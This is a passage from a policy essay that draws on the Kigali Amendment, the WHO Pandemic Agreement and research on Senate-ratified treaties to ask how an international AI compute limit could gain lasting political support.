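The Kigali Amendment of 2016 shows how a treaty can gain business supporters. It extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate. American companies such as Honeywell and Chemours had invested heavily in substitutes. A phasedown would make their customers switch to these substitutes, and a common timetable would open foreign markets for them.

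These companies and the makers of air conditioners lobbied for the amendment alongside environmental groups. An industry study predicted that joining it would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, as part of a spending bill that Trump signed. Its lead sponsors in the Senate were a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell made an HFC substitute, and a Democrat from Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters.

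The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. Senators also voted unanimously to require the government to seek an end to China's treatment as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol. The votes show that a climate treaty could win Republican support when it helped American manufacturers and let senators be firm with China. The industry had another reason to want the United States to join, because non-members faced the threat of future trade limits under the protocol.

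The arrangement has partly held since Trump returned to office. In January 2026 he ordered the United States to withdraw from the UN climate convention but not from the Montreal Protocol. In autumn 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed relaxing rules on which gases new equipment may use, arguing that this would save businesses and families money. The proposal did not change the national phasedown, which only Congress can rewrite. The equipment makers' trade association warned that relaxing the rules would keep demand for HFCs high while the law reduced their supply. Companies that had already redesigned their products therefore had a reason to defend the old deadlines, although some supermarkets welcomed the delay.

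### Who would defend a limit on AI?

The refrigerant companies supported a restriction because they sold substitutes for the restricted chemicals. A compute limit has no equally obvious winners. Companies that make monitoring equipment or build small, efficient models might gain, but they have far less money than the companies whose largest training runs the limit would stop.

Firms that already comply are less reliable supporters than they seem. An AI company that has paid for audits will want its rivals to pay too, so it may oppose an exemption for one of them. But if the United States left the agreement, every American company would be free of the cost. A chemical company that has rebuilt its factory cannot cheaply go back to the old product, whereas an AI company with a monitored data centre could begin a forbidden training run as soon as the monitoring stopped.

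Safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, would lose work if testing stopped being compulsory. They would also be credible witnesses in a dispute about whether the limit was still necessary. But they are a small group, and opponents could accuse them of defending their own income. If they had contracts with an international inspectorate, they might help more by suing than by lobbying.

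Insurers have more money and good reason to fear a disaster that produced thousands of claims at once. But they usually respond to such a risk by excluding it from their policies, and several American insurers began seeking permission to do this for AI in 2025. An insurer that has excluded a risk has little reason to lobby against it. If the law required AI developers to carry insurance, insurers would have to consider safety more closely, but they might still prefer charging high premiums to a ban.

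Legislators could create beneficiaries of the agreement by funding monitored computing for hospitals and universities in many states, on the condition that the agreement stayed in force. Members of Congress would then hear objections from local institutions before voting to leave. Building this support would take years, so the agreement would have few such defenders when the first hostile government took office.

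### Sovereignty language in the WHO Pandemic Agreement

Negotiations on a pandemic agreement began in 2022, and opponents soon claimed online that it would let the WHO impose lockdowns and vaccine mandates. The campaign resembled the one against the migration compact, but supporters responded much earlier this time. The first full draft, in February 2023, affirmed each state's sovereignty over public health, and later drafts were more explicit. By early 2024, WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus was denouncing what he called a torrent of "fake news, lies, and conspiracy theories", The BMJ reported.

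Article 22 of the final agreement (WHO, 2025) gives the organisation's staff no authority to direct national laws or policies, and specifically none to order states to ban travellers, mandate vaccines or impose lockdowns. States can also use reservations to exempt themselves from particular provisions, and can make explanatory declarations like those Belgium and the Netherlands made about the migration compact. Any party can leave after two years, on one year's notice.

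The explicit wording did not end the false claims. *Finalising the WHO Pandemic Agreement for a safer future*, written more than three years into the process, still called misinformation a major concern. But in May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it the next day. The abstainers included Israel, Italy, Poland and Slovakia, all of which had also stayed out of the migration compact. The wording may have kept some of them from voting against the agreement. The recent memory of COVID-19 may have mattered more, and the United States, the most likely opponent, had already left the talks.

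The Trump administration did act against a related set of rules, the International Health Regulations, which are binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Amendments bind every state that does not reject them by a deadline. The WHO's members amended the regulations in 2024, and the United States rejected the changes on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The health department (HHS) announced the rejection in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), along with a claim that the amendments would let the WHO order global lockdowns. Tedros replied that the organisation could not do this and that the amendments were clear about sovereignty, according to The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*.

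In their joint statement, Rubio and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also objected to vague terms, digital health documents and Chinese influence over the WHO, and promised that "unelected global actors" would not decide American health policy (HHS). A sentence about lockdowns could not have answered all these objections. Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments, according to the campaign group C-Fam in *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel*.

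Treating silence as consent has advantages for a compute limit, because thresholds must change quickly and few governments would bother to object. The Pandemic Agreement lets members use a similar procedure for technical annexes, giving them six months to refuse. But the procedure allowed Rubio and Kennedy to complain that the health amendments would have bound Americans even after the country left the WHO. The deadline for refusing also gives opponents a date to organise around.

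No country had signed the Pandemic Agreement by late 2026, because signing cannot begin until the assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a dispute about fairness, not sovereignty over lockdowns. African countries and others insist that those who share samples and data receive a share of the resulting vaccines and medicines on equal terms. The annex was due in May 2026, and the new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

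The sovereignty wording has therefore not yet faced its hardest test, which would be ratification votes in national parliaments. One of the agreement's architects has warned that delay could endanger the whole process (Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026)). Each extra year also means more elections before anyone ratifies. Still, the agreement's opponents remain few. Only the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against a separate UN declaration on pandemics in October 2026, as IBTimes UK's *'They Are Going To Kill Us'* (2026) reports.

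Drafters of an AI safety agreement should include similar wording because it has little downside and gives wavering governments something to show their voters. But they could offer less reassurance than the WHO, which could truthfully deny that it would order lockdowns, because a compute limit really would stop companies from training some models. They could still truthfully promise that inspectors would not examine personal computers and that people could keep using the models they already had.

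### Quiet cooperation or public ratification?

Governments could avoid a ratification fight by leaving cooperation to officials, but agreements approved by legislatures may last longer. The best evidence is *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, in which Nyarko examined 7,966 American agreements listed as in force between 1982 and 2012. A typical Senate-approved treaty had about a 15 percent chance of ending during that period, compared with 50 percent for a typical executive agreement. The gap remained after Nyarko accounted for subject, partner country, president and the balance of power in the Senate.

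Nyarko's explanation is that winning two thirds of the Senate takes a lot of effort, so presidents do it only for promises they take seriously. If so, treaties should have the greatest advantage when the Senate is hardest to persuade. Nyarko's estimates imply that treaty status cut the risk of an agreement ending by about 73 percent when presidents had little Senate support, and 69 percent when they had more. The difference is small, and Nyarko calls this part of the evidence preliminary.

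Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many executive agreements end because the parties intended them to. The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on farm exports between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count the expiry of such an agreement as a failure, even though the cooperation continued. In a sample of 76 American agreements, Koremenos found that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. This probably explains a good part of the gap in durability that Nyarko found, though nobody has worked out how much.

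Even the remaining gap may not mean that a Senate vote makes an agreement last. Senators tend to approve agreements that already have bipartisan support, and those would probably last whatever their legal form. A president who narrowly gets a divisive compute limit through the Senate should not expect it to be as durable as an uncontroversial tax treaty.

Seeking ratification can also end in a public defeat. In 1999 the US Senate voted down a global ban on nuclear tests, with only 48 senators in favour. The United States still carried out no nuclear explosions in the following 25 years, because successive governments saw little need to test. But a foreign government might have seen this restraint as weaker evidence of commitment than a ratified treaty.

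Quiet cooperation seems to suit work that officials can do under existing law, such as comparing tests or reporting incidents. The American and British AI safety institutes continued much of their technical work through changes of government. But officials need legal authority to stop a company from training a model, and a long-term limit would almost certainly need legislation. Trying to keep such a limit quiet would also repeat the mistake made with the migration compact, which many Austrians first heard about from its opponents.

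The Kigali Amendment suggests a way to spread the political risk over time. Congress passed the domestic phasedown with little public attention, companies began to adapt, and the Senate approved the treaty almost two years later. Congress could likewise pass a compute limit that took effect only once China had adopted an equivalent one and inspectors could check both. By the time senators voted on the treaty, American companies would have had time to prepare for its rules. The drawback is that the law would show China what limit the United States was willing to accept while the two countries were still negotiating.
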